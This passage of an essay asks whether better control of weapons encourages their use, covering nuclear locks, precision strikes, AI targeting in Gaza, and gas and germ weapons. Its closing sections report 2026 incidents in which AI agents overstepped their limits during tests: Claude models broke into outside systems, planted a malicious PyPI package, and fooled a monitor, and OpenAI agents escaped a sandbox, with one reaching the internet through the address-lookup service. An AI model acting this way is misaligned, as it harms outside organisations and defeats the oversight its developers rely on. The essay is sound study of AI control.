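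In May 1962 Wiesner sent Kennedy a memo listing four things a lock might do, each harder than the last. A lock might stop a single deranged person, satisfy the legal requirement for American control, prevent American or allied troops from firing without orders during a crisis, or make a weapon useless to a group or government that had seized it. He thought the available locks would probably stop a deranged individual and would deter troops from firing without orders. Making a seized weapon useless would require further work on ways to make it destroy itself.

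Wiesner also set out five options. The smallest would put locks on the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and on the bombs on four alert aircraft in each allied squadron by June 1963, at a cost of $2.9 million. The largest would cover every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO in Europe, American or allied, including those in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters. Installation would take until August 1964, and the administration asked Congress for $23.3 million.

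Kennedy chose the largest option. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (6 June 1962) committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons "now dispersed and to be dispersed to NATO commands". The wording assumed that more weapons would be deployed. In March 1963 the government gave the project top priority, according to the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963).

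Kennedy may have included American units partly to avoid insulting the allies. OpEd News suggests that he may have rejected the smallest option because it seemed unfair. Holifield complained about the same principle in another case, in which the United States decided not to put its more powerful two-stage bombs on allied alert aircraft and removed them from American ones too.

### Military resistance and the Minuteman codes

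The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could be expected to improve both safety and readiness. Their chairman, General Lyman Lemnitzer, told Holifield's committee that locks were useful where allies might get hold of a weapon. He opposed rushing to lock weapons solely in American hands, because communications would be poor in a nuclear war and American troops might be left with weapons they could not fire if an explosion destroyed a headquarters. Holifield largely agreed. He had wanted locks to protect against sabotage and seizure abroad, and saw no need for them on American ships.

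Wiesner's memo contains a good reply to Lemnitzer. Headquarters could send the code wherever it could send the order to fire, so a unit that was cut off would receive neither. A lock would therefore prevent an authorised attack mainly where commanders had permission to fire without a new order. President Eisenhower had given some commanders this permission in advance. Unless they also had the code, a lock would have reduced the chance of retaliation after a surprise attack.

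The dispute lasted longest over Minuteman, a long-range missile that the Air Force kept in underground silos in the United States. In August 1963 officials put off a decision until they had a report on whether locks were feasible, according to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, later said he had personally made sure that the missiles had locks. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, told him that everyone on the crews had known the combination. According to Blair's account, quoted in *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence*, McNamara replied that he was "absolutely shocked and outraged".

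According to Blair, the code for enabling Minuteman missiles was eight zeros. The Air Force told Congress that crews had never used such a code to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair (2015) replied by citing the 1973 technical manual, which required crews to keep the code switches at 00000000 under normal conditions. Their launch checklist had no step for entering any other code. Blair's main point was that, whatever the code was, crews had everything they needed for a launch on site until 1977. The official history of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, also supports this. According to that history, the command needed in 1977 to remove the enabling code from the launch centres and end their "independent launch capability".

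The command fitted real locks in 1977 as part of a plan to save money by employing fewer crew members. Each would have to work more often, so to make this bearable, the command planned to let one of the two people on duty sleep. That meant relaxing the rule that two people must watch each other whenever they are near nuclear weapons or their controls. The new locks compensated by requiring a code that crews would receive only with a launch order.

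This is the clearest documented case of a lock leading an organisation to relax another safeguard. The missiles were probably still safer overall. Blair says crews had already been sleeping on duty against the rules, so the change added a lock without making crews much less watchful. The change also did not put more missiles on alert, since the Air Force had already kept Minutemen ready to launch for about 15 years without an effective lock.

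### Did locks keep weapons in Europe?

Kennedy's pause is the best evidence that locks made deployment easier. He stopped sending weapons to allies because he thought control over them was too weak, then resumed once locks were planned. Locks allowed him to keep the bombs where they were instead of choosing among less convenient remedies. The Joint Committee had recommended moving weapons back from the front, so that commanders would not fire them on their own initiative when enemy troops were about to overrun their positions. Kennedy could also have taken bombs off allied aircraft, but those aircraft would then have taken longer to respond to an attack.

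But a plan for locks was enough to end the pause. Even on Wiesner's timetable, installation would have continued until August 1964. In the speech he was due to give in Dallas on the day he was assassinated in November 1963, Kennedy planned to say that tactical nuclear forces in Western Europe had grown by 60 percent during his presidency, so at least some of this growth came before the locks were in place. The locks were supposed to make the weapons acceptable, and they may have reassured officials and Congress, but the weapons spent months or years in Europe without them.

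There were also other ways to reassure Congress. At the 1962 hearing, Holifield reported that a recent inspection had found great improvements in the security of NATO's weapons, including more careful selection and training of the Americans who guarded them. If engineers had failed to produce a lock, Kennedy could have relied on more guards, stricter procedures or a change in the law. All of these would have been less secure than a lock, but American officials would still have wanted the weapons in Europe to deter the Soviet Union, make up for weaker conventional forces and show allies that the United States would defend them.

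The American stockpile in Europe later shrank from thousands of weapons to about 100, even though modern PALs are much better than those of 1962. The largest cuts came when the Soviet threat collapsed, and Ferguson thinks the remaining weapons stayed through the 1990s largely to hold NATO together. Political changes therefore explain the size of the stockpile much better than locks do.

American ballistic missile submarines began patrols in 1960 and spent the rest of the Cold War without PALs on their missiles. The Navy relied on requiring several crew members to act together to launch a missile, and no foreign army was near the weapons. Presidents therefore did not treat a lock as a condition for keeping American-held weapons on alert. Locks mattered most for weapons on allied aircraft, where a single American guard might have to stop a pilot.

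### A weapon too small for a lock

The Davy Crockett nuclear gun had a range of only about 2.4 miles, so its crew had to be close to the front. Wiesner's plan included no lock for it because it was small and might be deployed that far forward. Pentagon officials hoped to fit one anyway, but the lock proved too heavy.

The Davy Crockett's deployment suggests that presidents did not insist on locks for every nuclear weapon sent to Europe. The Army introduced the weapon there without a lock in 1962, the year Kennedy signed NSAM 160. According to Task & Purpose, the Army also sent it to South Korea, Okinawa, Guam and Hawaii. American officials worried about "unauthorized firing" in a crisis, as OpEd News reports, and the plan was to make the weapon available to West German forces if war broke out. Even so, in May 1965 the Pentagon denied that it intended to withdraw the weapon from Europe. Five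 American divisions had it by then, according to The Press (1965), a New Zealand newspaper.

The Davy Crockett, a nuclear gun without a lock, was deployed in West Germany until 1967. The lack of a lock may have shortened its stay, since many lockable weapons, including larger nuclear artillery shells, remained in Europe until the end of the Cold War. Brookings' *The Davy Crockett* describes a similar weapon that lasted longer, the Special Atomic Demolition Munition, which was in service from 1964 to 1989. This nuclear land mine weighed 58.6 pounds, used a variant of the same warhead, and had a combination lock on the cover over its controls.

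However, the two weapons had different uses. Engineers would place the mine to block a pass or destroy a bridge, while an infantry crew would fire the Davy Crockett at advancing troops. The gun also had a short range and poor accuracy, and its crew risked exposure to radiation. Newer artillery could fire nuclear shells from much farther away. These defects could explain the withdrawal even if nobody had worried about unauthorised firing. Officials were willing to deploy a weapon without a lock for at least five years, but it is unclear from this case how much longer they would have kept it deployed if it had had one.

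### Sharing locks with new nuclear states

The same dispute arises when a new nuclear state has poor safeguards. Feaver and Niou (1996), in *Managing Nuclear Proliferation*, observe that denying technology to states that build the bomb anyway makes unsafe arsenals more likely. They consider whether the United States should condemn the new nuclear state and hope it disarms, attack it before it has a working arsenal, or help it make its weapons safer. The best choice depends partly on how strongly the United States opposes the spread of nuclear weapons in general, and partly on the new state's size, relationship with the United States and tolerance for risk.

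Feaver and Niou also argue that timing matters, and they distinguish states that have not yet built a weapon from those that have built one, begun to deploy it or fully deployed it. The effect of a lock depends on the stage. A leader who does not trust the army may keep weapons in storage, perhaps in pieces. A lock would make it safer to assemble them and send them to military units, so offering one at this stage could encourage deployment. Once the weapons are with those units, a lock mostly reduces the risk that someone will use them without orders.

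The question became urgent in Pakistan's case after the attacks of September 2001, when analysts feared that terrorists might obtain one of its nuclear weapons and assassins repeatedly tried to kill President Musharraf. The Congressional Research Service noted that Pakistan also had strong reasons to deploy its weapons near the front, because India's conventional forces were stronger and Pakistan was prepared to use nuclear weapons first. One view was that this made locks more valuable, since the weapons might go to the front in a crisis anyway. The opposing view was that locks would remove one of the few reasons to keep the weapons in storage.

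Other safety measures have similar drawbacks. If Pakistan kept all its nuclear weapons at a few well-guarded sites, they would be harder to steal but easier for India to destroy in a surprise attack. Pakistan might therefore disperse them during a crisis, when they would be hardest to control.

The United States did not share its nuclear weapon locks, called permissive action links (PALs), with Pakistan. An American official said in October 2001 that domestic and international law could limit any help, according to the Arms Control Association (2001). Pakistan is not a recognised nuclear weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and critics feared that assistance would look like acceptance of its arsenal. Arms Control Wonk's *No PALs For Paks* (2007) quotes a later article by the New York Times reporters David Sanger and William Broad, who confirmed that the Bush administration had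 debated sharing PALs and decided it could not. They added that Pakistani officials suspected any American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

Pakistani officials say they have developed their own coded locks. In 2011 Pakistan also tested the Nasr, a short-range missile intended for nuclear use on the battlefield. Pakistan thus developed the kind of weapon that most needs a lock even though the United States refused to share its own. It is unclear whether sharing American locks would have led Pakistan to deploy more weapons or only made the same ones safer, and outsiders do not know how good Pakistan's own locks are.

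*Friendly Proliferation* (Chevreuil, 2026) describes renewed discussion of whether the United States should let or help some allies acquire nuclear weapons. Under NATO's existing arrangement, the United States keeps the codes for the bombs that allied pilots would drop. If an ally had its own arsenal, its government would presumably hold the codes. American locks could then guard against thieves and disobedient officers, but they would not give Washington control over the ally's decisions.

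### Unauthorised use, authorised use and deployment

A PAL gives strong protection against unauthorised use if leaders keep the codes away from the people holding the weapons. No one has exploded a nuclear weapon without authority, with or without a lock, so counting attacks cannot show the benefit. The case for locks rests on situations like the one Agnew saw in Germany, where a pilot with a loaded bomb needed only to get past a sentry. A good code would have stopped that pilot from using the bomb even if he had taken off with it.

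A permissive action link (PAL) does not restrain a leader who has the codes. In *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, July 21*, Kennedy's military adviser, General Maxwell Taylor, passed on a staff finding that a president could transfer American nuclear weapons to allies once hostilities began. The president would only have to release the codes as well. Blair's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018) argues that the United States needs major changes to restrain a president who wants to use nuclear weapons first without apparent cause. A PAL would help such a president's order work as intended.

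Governments could build a lock that restrains leaders. When the United States supplied Thor missiles to Britain in 1958, the two countries agreed on a two-key system so that neither could launch them alone. But American presidents refused to accept a similar limit on their own forces. They wanted locks that they could open but their subordinates could not. The National Security Archive's *Consultation is Presidential Business* (2005) recounts how President Truman privately promised the British prime minister in 1950 to consult him before using the bomb, unless the United States was under attack, but would not put the promise in writing. In 1962, the year of NSAM 160, the United States agreed to consult its NATO allies about nuclear use only if there was time.

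There is no good evidence that PALs made presidents readier to order a nuclear attack. The locks might have reduced the pressure to order one, since a president who trusted them could wait in a crisis without worrying that an officer would fire without orders. But no president has ordered a nuclear attack since 1945, so there are no cases that could settle the question.

Locks probably affected deployment, but mainly by making it easier to keep weapons with allies in the 1960s. If a lock cuts the chance of unauthorised use by 90 percent for each weapon, a government would have to deploy ten times as many weapons to return to the original risk. On that assumption, even if locks had caused all of the 60 percent growth in deployed weapons under Kennedy, the total risk of unauthorised use would still have fallen by 84 percent. However, locks do little to prevent a crash or fire from scattering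 plutonium, and that risk would have risen by 60 percent.

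## Whether more frequent use outweighs less harm per use

Total harm depends on the number of attacks and the harm each one does, but also on the risk that an attack starts something larger:

total harm = number of uses × (direct harm per use + chance of escalation × harm if it happens).

Direct harm means the deaths, injuries and destruction that the attack itself causes.

Under the decision rule described earlier, raising a weapon's chance of success from 60 to 90 percent increased the number of attacks from 13.5 to 51.3 per hundred crises. The table below continues that example, using invented numbers to illustrate the calculation. Each escalation in it does 10,000 units of harm.

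| Weapon | Attacks per 100 crises | Direct harm per attack | Chance of escalation per attack | Total harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old | 13.5 | 100 | none | 1,350 |
| New | 51.3 | 20 | none | 1,030 |
| New | 51.3 | 40 | none | 2,050 |
| Old | 13.5 | 100 | 1% | 2,700 |
| New | 51.3 | 20 | 1% | 6,160 |
| New | 51.3 | 20 | 0.33% | 2,700 |

With the new weapon, attacks become 3.8 times as common, so without escalation, total harm stays the same only if harm per attack falls from 100 units to about 26. If it falls only to 40, total harm rises by about half.

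A small risk of escalation can outweigh all the direct harm. A 1 percent chance adds 100 units of expected harm to each attack, five times the new weapon's direct harm. To break even, better control would also have to cut that chance to about 0.33 percent.

The real chance that a strike will lead to war is hard to estimate. American drones struck Pakistan about 420 times between 2004 and 2016 without starting a war between the two countries. If each strike had carried an independent 1 percent chance of war, the chance of avoiding war throughout the campaign would have been about 1.5 percent. At 0.33 percent per strike, it would have been about 25 percent. A 1 percent risk therefore looks too high for those strikes, though perhaps not for strikes on a state that, unlike Pakistan, had not tacitly accepted them. Lin-Greenberg found that states react mildly to losing a drone, but that finding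 doesn't cover how they react to a drone strike.

### How many civilians precise strikes kill

In *The Uncounted*, Khan and Gopal (2017) found that about one in five of the airstrikes they investigated in northern Iraq had killed a civilian. By the coalition's own figures, the rate for Iraq was one in 157. The strikes were part of the American-led air war against the Islamic State (ISIS), which President Obama called "the most precise air campaign in history". Khan and Gopal visited all 103 sites that they identified as hit from the air under ISIS rule in two town centres and a district of Mosul. They interviewed witnesses, dug for bomb fragments, compared satellite images and mapped the buildings ISIS had used.

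The Iraqi air force carried out some of the 103 strikes, so Khan and Gopal gave the coordinates to American analysts, who matched 30 sites to strikes in the coalition's log. Six of those 30 strikes had killed at least 21 civilians in total, or 0.7 deaths per strike across all 30. The coalition had acknowledged 466 civilian deaths in more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or about 0.03 per strike.

A sample of thirty strikes cannot establish the rate of civilian deaths for the whole war. All three areas were built up, and strikes on fighters in open country presumably killed fewer civilians. But even if four fifths of all coalition strikes had killed nobody, a rate of 0.7 civilian deaths per strike for the rest would imply about four times the official toll. The sample also left out western Mosul, which may have had the most civilian deaths.

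Khan's later investigation for the New York Times, reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*, helps to explain the gap. The Times obtained 1,311 of the military's confidential assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. Military investigators visited the strike site in only one case and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two. Where journalists or private organisations had already investigated on the ground, the death toll the military acknowledged roughly matched theirs. In the other cases that the military accepted, the Times found nearly twice as many civilian casualties as the military had. The military concluded that between 7 and 24 civilians might have died at Tokhar, a Syrian hamlet bombed in July 2016, but the Times documented more than 120 deaths there.

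Undercounting can mislead a government about whether a weapon has reduced total harm. In the invented example, suppose officials believe that each attack with the new weapon does 2 units of direct harm when it does 40. Leaving escalation aside, they would expect total harm to fall from 1,350 to about 100, but it would rise to about 2,050.

The sum also leaves out any harm that attacks prevent. In downtown Qaiyara, one of the towns Khan and Gopal studied, air strikes killed 43 civilians in two years. According to the Iraqi federal police, ISIS executed 18 there in the same period. The bombing helped to end ISIS's rule. A rise in total harm therefore has to be weighed against what the attacks achieve.

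### Why accurate bombs hit the wrong people

In September 2015 coalition aircraft bombed two neighbouring houses in Mosul and killed Basim Razzo's wife, daughter, brother and nephew. The coalition posted a video of the strike online and described the target as a car-bomb factory. Both houses took direct hits, and Razzo told Khan and Gopal that the strike "was not a mistake."

For about half of the strikes that had killed civilians, Khan and Gopal found no discernible ISIS target nearby. Many of these strikes seem to have relied on poor or outdated intelligence. In Qaiyara, an informant reported a mortar under some trees near the rail yard. ISIS moved the mortar before the coalition acted on the report, and the strike killed five members of a family living nearby.

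Misidentification appears in only 4 percent of cases in American records. At the casualty sites the Times visited, it was a major factor in 17 percent of incidents and nearly a third of civilian deaths and injuries. A more common problem was failing to notice that civilians were present, which contributed to nearly three quarters of the deaths and injuries at those sites. Analysts sometimes watched as little as 11 seconds of video before deciding that an area was clear. They also missed families who were indoors during the Ramadan fast or sheltering together from the fighting. The Times went mostly to places where civilians had reportedly been hurt, so these shares don't describe strikes in general.

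Planners can also identify a target correctly but misjudge the effects of hitting it. Before a strike on a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, in June 2015, American specialists reworked their calculations until their model predicted no civilian deaths. Dutch aircraft bombed the factory, the explosives inside went off, and as many as 70 people died.

Better aim does not prevent these errors. Suppose that 30 of the old weapon's 100 units of direct harm came from attacks on wrongly identified targets. Perfect accuracy could remove at most the other 70, so each attack would still cause at least 30 units of harm, above the break-even point of 26. To get below that point, the attacker would also need better intelligence.

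On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck a primary school in Minab, southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report on an unreleased Pentagon review, which attributed the strike to old intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI.

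Bloomberg also reported that Maven, an AI system the Pentagon uses for targeting, had recommended the site. AI's role was still unresolved in late October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The US command for the region has since tightened its targeting procedures and, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence.

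### Longer lists of targets

Lawrence Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser, thinks the American military uses its gains in precision to make extra attacks rather than to reduce the risk to civilians. In the Times investigation reprinted by The Pulitzer Prizes, he says it uses its new weapons "so we can make attacks that maybe we couldn't do before", such as strikes in city streets. This is an expert's judgement, not a measurement, though Lewis had studied the military's own records of civilian deaths.

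The best-documented expansion of a target list took place in Gaza. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) draws on interviews with more than 100 Israeli soldiers and officials. On 7 October 2023, hours after Hamas and its allies attacked Israel and killed up to 1,200 people, Israel's military leaders issued an order that let mid-ranking officers strike even the lowest-ranking militants and risk killing up to 20 civilians each time. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers had often approved strikes only if they expected to hurt no civilians.

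The air force used up much of its list of vetted targets within days, and intelligence officers turned to software to find more. One system, the Gospel, suggests buildings to attack. The legal scholar Tal Mimran estimates that 20 officers might once have produced 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). He thinks the Gospel and related systems could suggest about 200 in 10 to 12 days, at least 50 times as fast.

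+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, reports that a second system, Lavender, rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it marked 37,000 people. The army checked several hundred of them by hand, found that about 90 percent of those belonged to Hamas, and approved the system for general use. One officer said he then spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to check that it was a man.

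At an error rate of 10 percent, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked. The real number may have been higher, because officers lowered the score needed for an attack on days when they ran short of targets. A lower cut-off adds people who resemble known militants less closely and are therefore more likely to be civilians.

The Israeli military denies using AI to decide who was a militant and says the systems only assist analysts, who must verify each target independently. Officers told Kingsley that the amount of checking varied between units, and three said some units treated a listing in Lavender as confirmation. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four such tools and concluded that they relied on faulty data, but could not document when and where the military had used them. Nobody outside the military can therefore say how many deaths to attribute to the software. The change in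 the rules is better established because the military acknowledges it.

The order to attack junior militants came about two weeks before the army approved the general use of Lavender, so the approval cannot have prompted the order. The software made the order practical, because officers could not have researched tens of thousands of people by hand. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the tools served speed more than accuracy. Without the tools, Israel might have attacked fewer people, or it might have bombed with even less idea of whom it was hitting.

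Accurate bombs can't explain the longer list either, because the army often did not use them on the people it had added. +972 Magazine's sources said that officers preferred unguided bombs for junior militants because guided ones were expensive and in short supply. In Mosul in 2016, an American officer similarly saved more precise weapons for other strikes, and a bomb aimed at one car hit three cars and killed three civilians. Additional attacks may therefore be less precise than those that earned the weapon its reputation for precision, which would raise the average harm per attack.

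The toll from a guided bomb still depends heavily on the attacker's rules. In 2014 Israel struck the home of Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in the militant group Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The military first telephoned neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile on the roof, and everyone escaped, including al-Najjar. On 10 October 2023 it dropped a guided one-ton bomb without warning on a building where he was visiting relatives, killing him and 20 members of his family.

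Whole campaigns differ in the same way. In the 1999 Kosovo campaign, NATO used roughly 23,000 bombs and missiles, about 35 percent of them guided, and killed about 500 civilians. Israel fired nearly 30,000 munitions into Gaza in the first seven weeks of the war that began in October 2023, and American intelligence analysts judged that December that more than half of its air-dropped munitions were guided. Gaza's health ministry counted about 15,000 dead by late November, including fighters. Even if only half were civilians, that is one civilian killed for every four munitions, compared with one for every 46 in Kosovo. Gaza is much more crowded, Hamas fought from among civilians and under their homes, and ground fighting caused some of the deaths. But Israel also chose to use very large bombs, and 90 percent of those it dropped in the first two weeks weighed 1,000 or 2,000 pounds.

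## Whether poor control keeps a dangerous technology unused

If better control encourages leaders to use a weapon, poor control should discourage them. Poison gas and disease are the obvious tests, because wind can blow gas back over the troops who released it and an infection can spread to people nobody meant to attack.

### Gas in the First World War

German troops near Ypres, in Belgium, waited many days for a wind that would carry chlorine over the French lines, and released the gas on 22 April 1915. The gas opened a gap several kilometres wide, but the German infantry advanced cautiously behind a cloud that could have harmed them too. Their generals had doubted the gas would work and had few reserves ready to follow.

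Britain replied with gas at Loos that September, when the wind was weak and in places blew the wrong way. The gas caused more than 2,000 British casualties, though few of them died. The main powers on the Western Front still used more gas every year until the war ended, and historians usually estimate that it injured or killed about 1.3 million people, of whom some 90,000 died.

Poor control influenced how armies used gas. During the First World War they came to rely mostly on artillery shells to deliver it, which made them less dependent on the wind. Armies used more gas as their control over it improved, which is what critics of controllable weapons would predict. But factories were also producing more gas, and once soldiers had masks, an army needed more of it to have the same effect.

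Under the decision rule described earlier, a weapon that often fails or backfires is worth using only when the stakes are high. They were very high in 1915, so the use of gas then fits the idea that poor control raises the threshold for use. But the stakes were at least as high in the Second World War, when the same powers hardly used gas in battle.

### Retaliation, norms and military value

All the main powers in the Second World War had poison gas. Allison and colleagues cite a 1949 study by Ochsner, who concluded that Hitler decided against large-scale gas warfare mainly because he feared that the Allies would use gas on Germany. When Churchill asked his military chiefs in July 1944 to consider gas attacks on Germany, they advised against them, partly because Germany could reply in kind.

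In 1915 neither side could do much damage to the other's cities with gas, but by 1940 both had bombers. This helps explain why the prospect of retaliation restrained governments in the Second World War but not in the First. Germany also had reason in 1915 to expect that its enemies would need time to catch up, and Britain took five months.

The later cases fit the same pattern.

| Conflict | Use of gas in battle | Could the target reply in kind? |
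| --- | --- | --- |
| First World War, 1915–18 | Heavy, by both sides | Not at first, but within months |
| Italy in Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Repeated | No |
| Japan in China, 1937–45 | Repeated | No |
| Second World War in Europe | Almost none | Yes, including against cities |
| Iraq against Iran, 1980s | Heavy | Barely |
| Iraq against the American-led coalition, 1991 | None | It could reply with worse |
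| Syrian civil war, from 2012 | Repeated | No, though other states could punish the government |

Iraq and Japan are the most informative cases, because each had gas while fighting two kinds of enemy. Iraqi forces gassed Iranian soldiers for years and killed thousands of Kurdish civilians at Halabja in March 1988. Three years later, Iraq still had gas but did not use it against the coalition, after the United States had warned of severe consequences. Japan used gas in China but almost never against American troops. Gas was no easier to control in the conflicts where they used it, so poor control can't explain the difference.

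Low military value is harder to separate from fear of retaliation as a reason for not using gas. An enemy without gas of its own usually also lacks masks, protective clothing and training. Ethiopian soldiers were therefore both safer to attack with gas and more vulnerable to it than an army that had gas would have been. In Europe, armies with masks would have lost much less to a gas attack, and fighting in protective gear would have slowed the attackers too. In Iraq's case, the coalition's bombing and fast ground offensive would also have made gas hard to use.

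Norms alone have a poor record of preventing the use of poison gas. Most European powers had agreed before 1914 not to fire shells designed only to spread it, yet both sides used gas in the First World War. Italy ratified the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of gas and germ weapons in war, and later used gas in Ethiopia. Nazi Germany murdered vast numbers of people in gas chambers but held back from using gas on the battlefield, so its leaders' restraint in battle can't have come from revulsion at gas.

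Syria shows how little a norm may achieve even when other states try to enforce it. After a nerve gas attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in August 2013, the government joined the treaty banning chemical weapons and gave up the stocks it admitted to having. But it gassed the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. The United States responded with an accurate, limited strike, firing 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base, but this did not deter another attack. A year later, the Syrian air force killed 43 people with chlorine in Douma, according to international inspectors.

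Public opinion may be a stronger restraint in democracies. In their survey, Allison and colleagues also found that, other things being equal, Americans disliked chemical and biological strikes almost as much as nuclear ones. The researchers note that chemical and biological weapons are hard to control, which makes it difficult to spare civilians. Poor control may therefore have helped create an aversion that now applies to any attack with these weapons, however careful. Something similar may be true of the nuclear taboo.

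The Allies also kept gas near the fighting even though it was hard to control. In December 1943 German aircraft bombed the Italian port of Bari and sank an American ship that was secretly carrying mustard gas in case Germany used gas first. Exposure to the gas killed more than 80 Allied servicemen and an unknown number of civilians. After the raid, the Allies still kept gas ready for retaliation.

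### Why Nixon gave up germ weapons

Germ weapons are a better case for the idea that poor control prevents use. Armies have very rarely used them, and the United States gave them up when no treaty required it to.

In the spring of 1969, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for an immediate review of gas and germ programmes, according to documents listed in the U.S. Department of State's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. No administration had fully reviewed them for more than 15 years, and members of Congress were pressing for a review. Until then, American doctrine had treated germ weapons as a way to deter germ attacks and retaliate for them.

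On 25 November 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would renounce germ weapons altogether. He said that they had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and could cause epidemics around the world. For chemical weapons, he promised only that the United States would never be the first to use lethal or incapacitating ones, which left it free to keep a stockpile for retaliation.

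This difference in treatment matches the difference in control, since gas disperses while an epidemic may keep spreading, but there were other reasons for it. The columnist Power (2003), in *Hypocrisy about biological weapons*, writes that Nixon privately saw little military use for germ weapons and wanted to appease public opinion during the Vietnam War. Nixon also gave up very little by renouncing them, because he had nuclear weapons as an alternative. His speechwriter William Safire later recalled him saying that the United States would never use germs and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

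According to the U.S. Department of State, the administration also hoped the decision would prepare the way for the Senate to ratify the Geneva Protocol, which the United States had signed but never joined. A case study summarised in the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013) attributes the decision to international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors.

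Unpredictability and low military value overlap as explanations, though, because a general who doesn't know when a weapon will take effect, or on whom, can't plan an attack around it. Poor control was a large part of why germ weapons were useless to the United States. Still, the United States had worked on them for more than 25 years, since the Second World War, and had built a large nuclear arsenal before this objection prevailed. Nixon's argument about epidemics was also too broad, because most of the American stockpile consisted of agents that do not readily pass from person to person.

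### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning the development and possession of germ weapons, then secretly expanded its own programme. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, and it included contagious diseases, which are the hardest germ weapons for an attacker to control. Soviet leaders had plenty of nuclear weapons, so they did not need germs as a cheap substitute. Former officials later said that many of them had assumed the American renunciation of germ weapons was a trick.

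In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The accident clearly showed poor control, but the government blamed contaminated meat and continued the programme.

However, the Soviet Union is not known to have used germ weapons in war. Poor control may have discouraged attacks without discouraging research and production. Governments have been willing to build and store germ weapons but have almost never used them in war. The one large exception is Japan, which used them against China in the early 1940s. In 1942, many Japanese soldiers reportedly fell ill and died when they entered areas their own side had attacked.

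### AI models that entered real systems

AI developers have also seen examples of poor control in their own systems. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected.

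In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked by one of those systems to get into a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear evidence that they were real.

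Anthropic then reran the model from points midway through the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the targets were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. But Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

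These failures were narrower than those of a model pursuing its own aims. Anthropic found that the models were trying to finish their assigned exercises and never tried to hide what they had done. It also thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and that the safeguards on its released products would have added protection that the tests lacked. But its pre-release checks had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. One of its newer monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

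In a simulated version of the same task, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took a severely harmful action about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic calls the 30 percent rate concerning but is unsure how well a simulation predicts behaviour elsewhere. Both newer models were already in production when Anthropic published these results.

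### Low risk, for now

Anthropic had made the case for continuing in August. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from their known misbehaviour is low, and that severe, pervasive, unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. A commentator's blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had nevertheless raised its risk rating for misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

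In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They judged Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

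The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. If METR is right, Anthropic was deploying models without having shown that it controlled them well, and the reason this seemed acceptable will weaken as the models improve.

### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

In July 2026, thousands of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a sandbox, a closed computing environment for testing, and hundreds of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI then halted reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on its newest models for two weeks. It also paused its largest training run.

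On 20 September another agent reached the internet. It was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found that it could send messages through the service that looks up internet addresses, and it used that service to question a public chatbot. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

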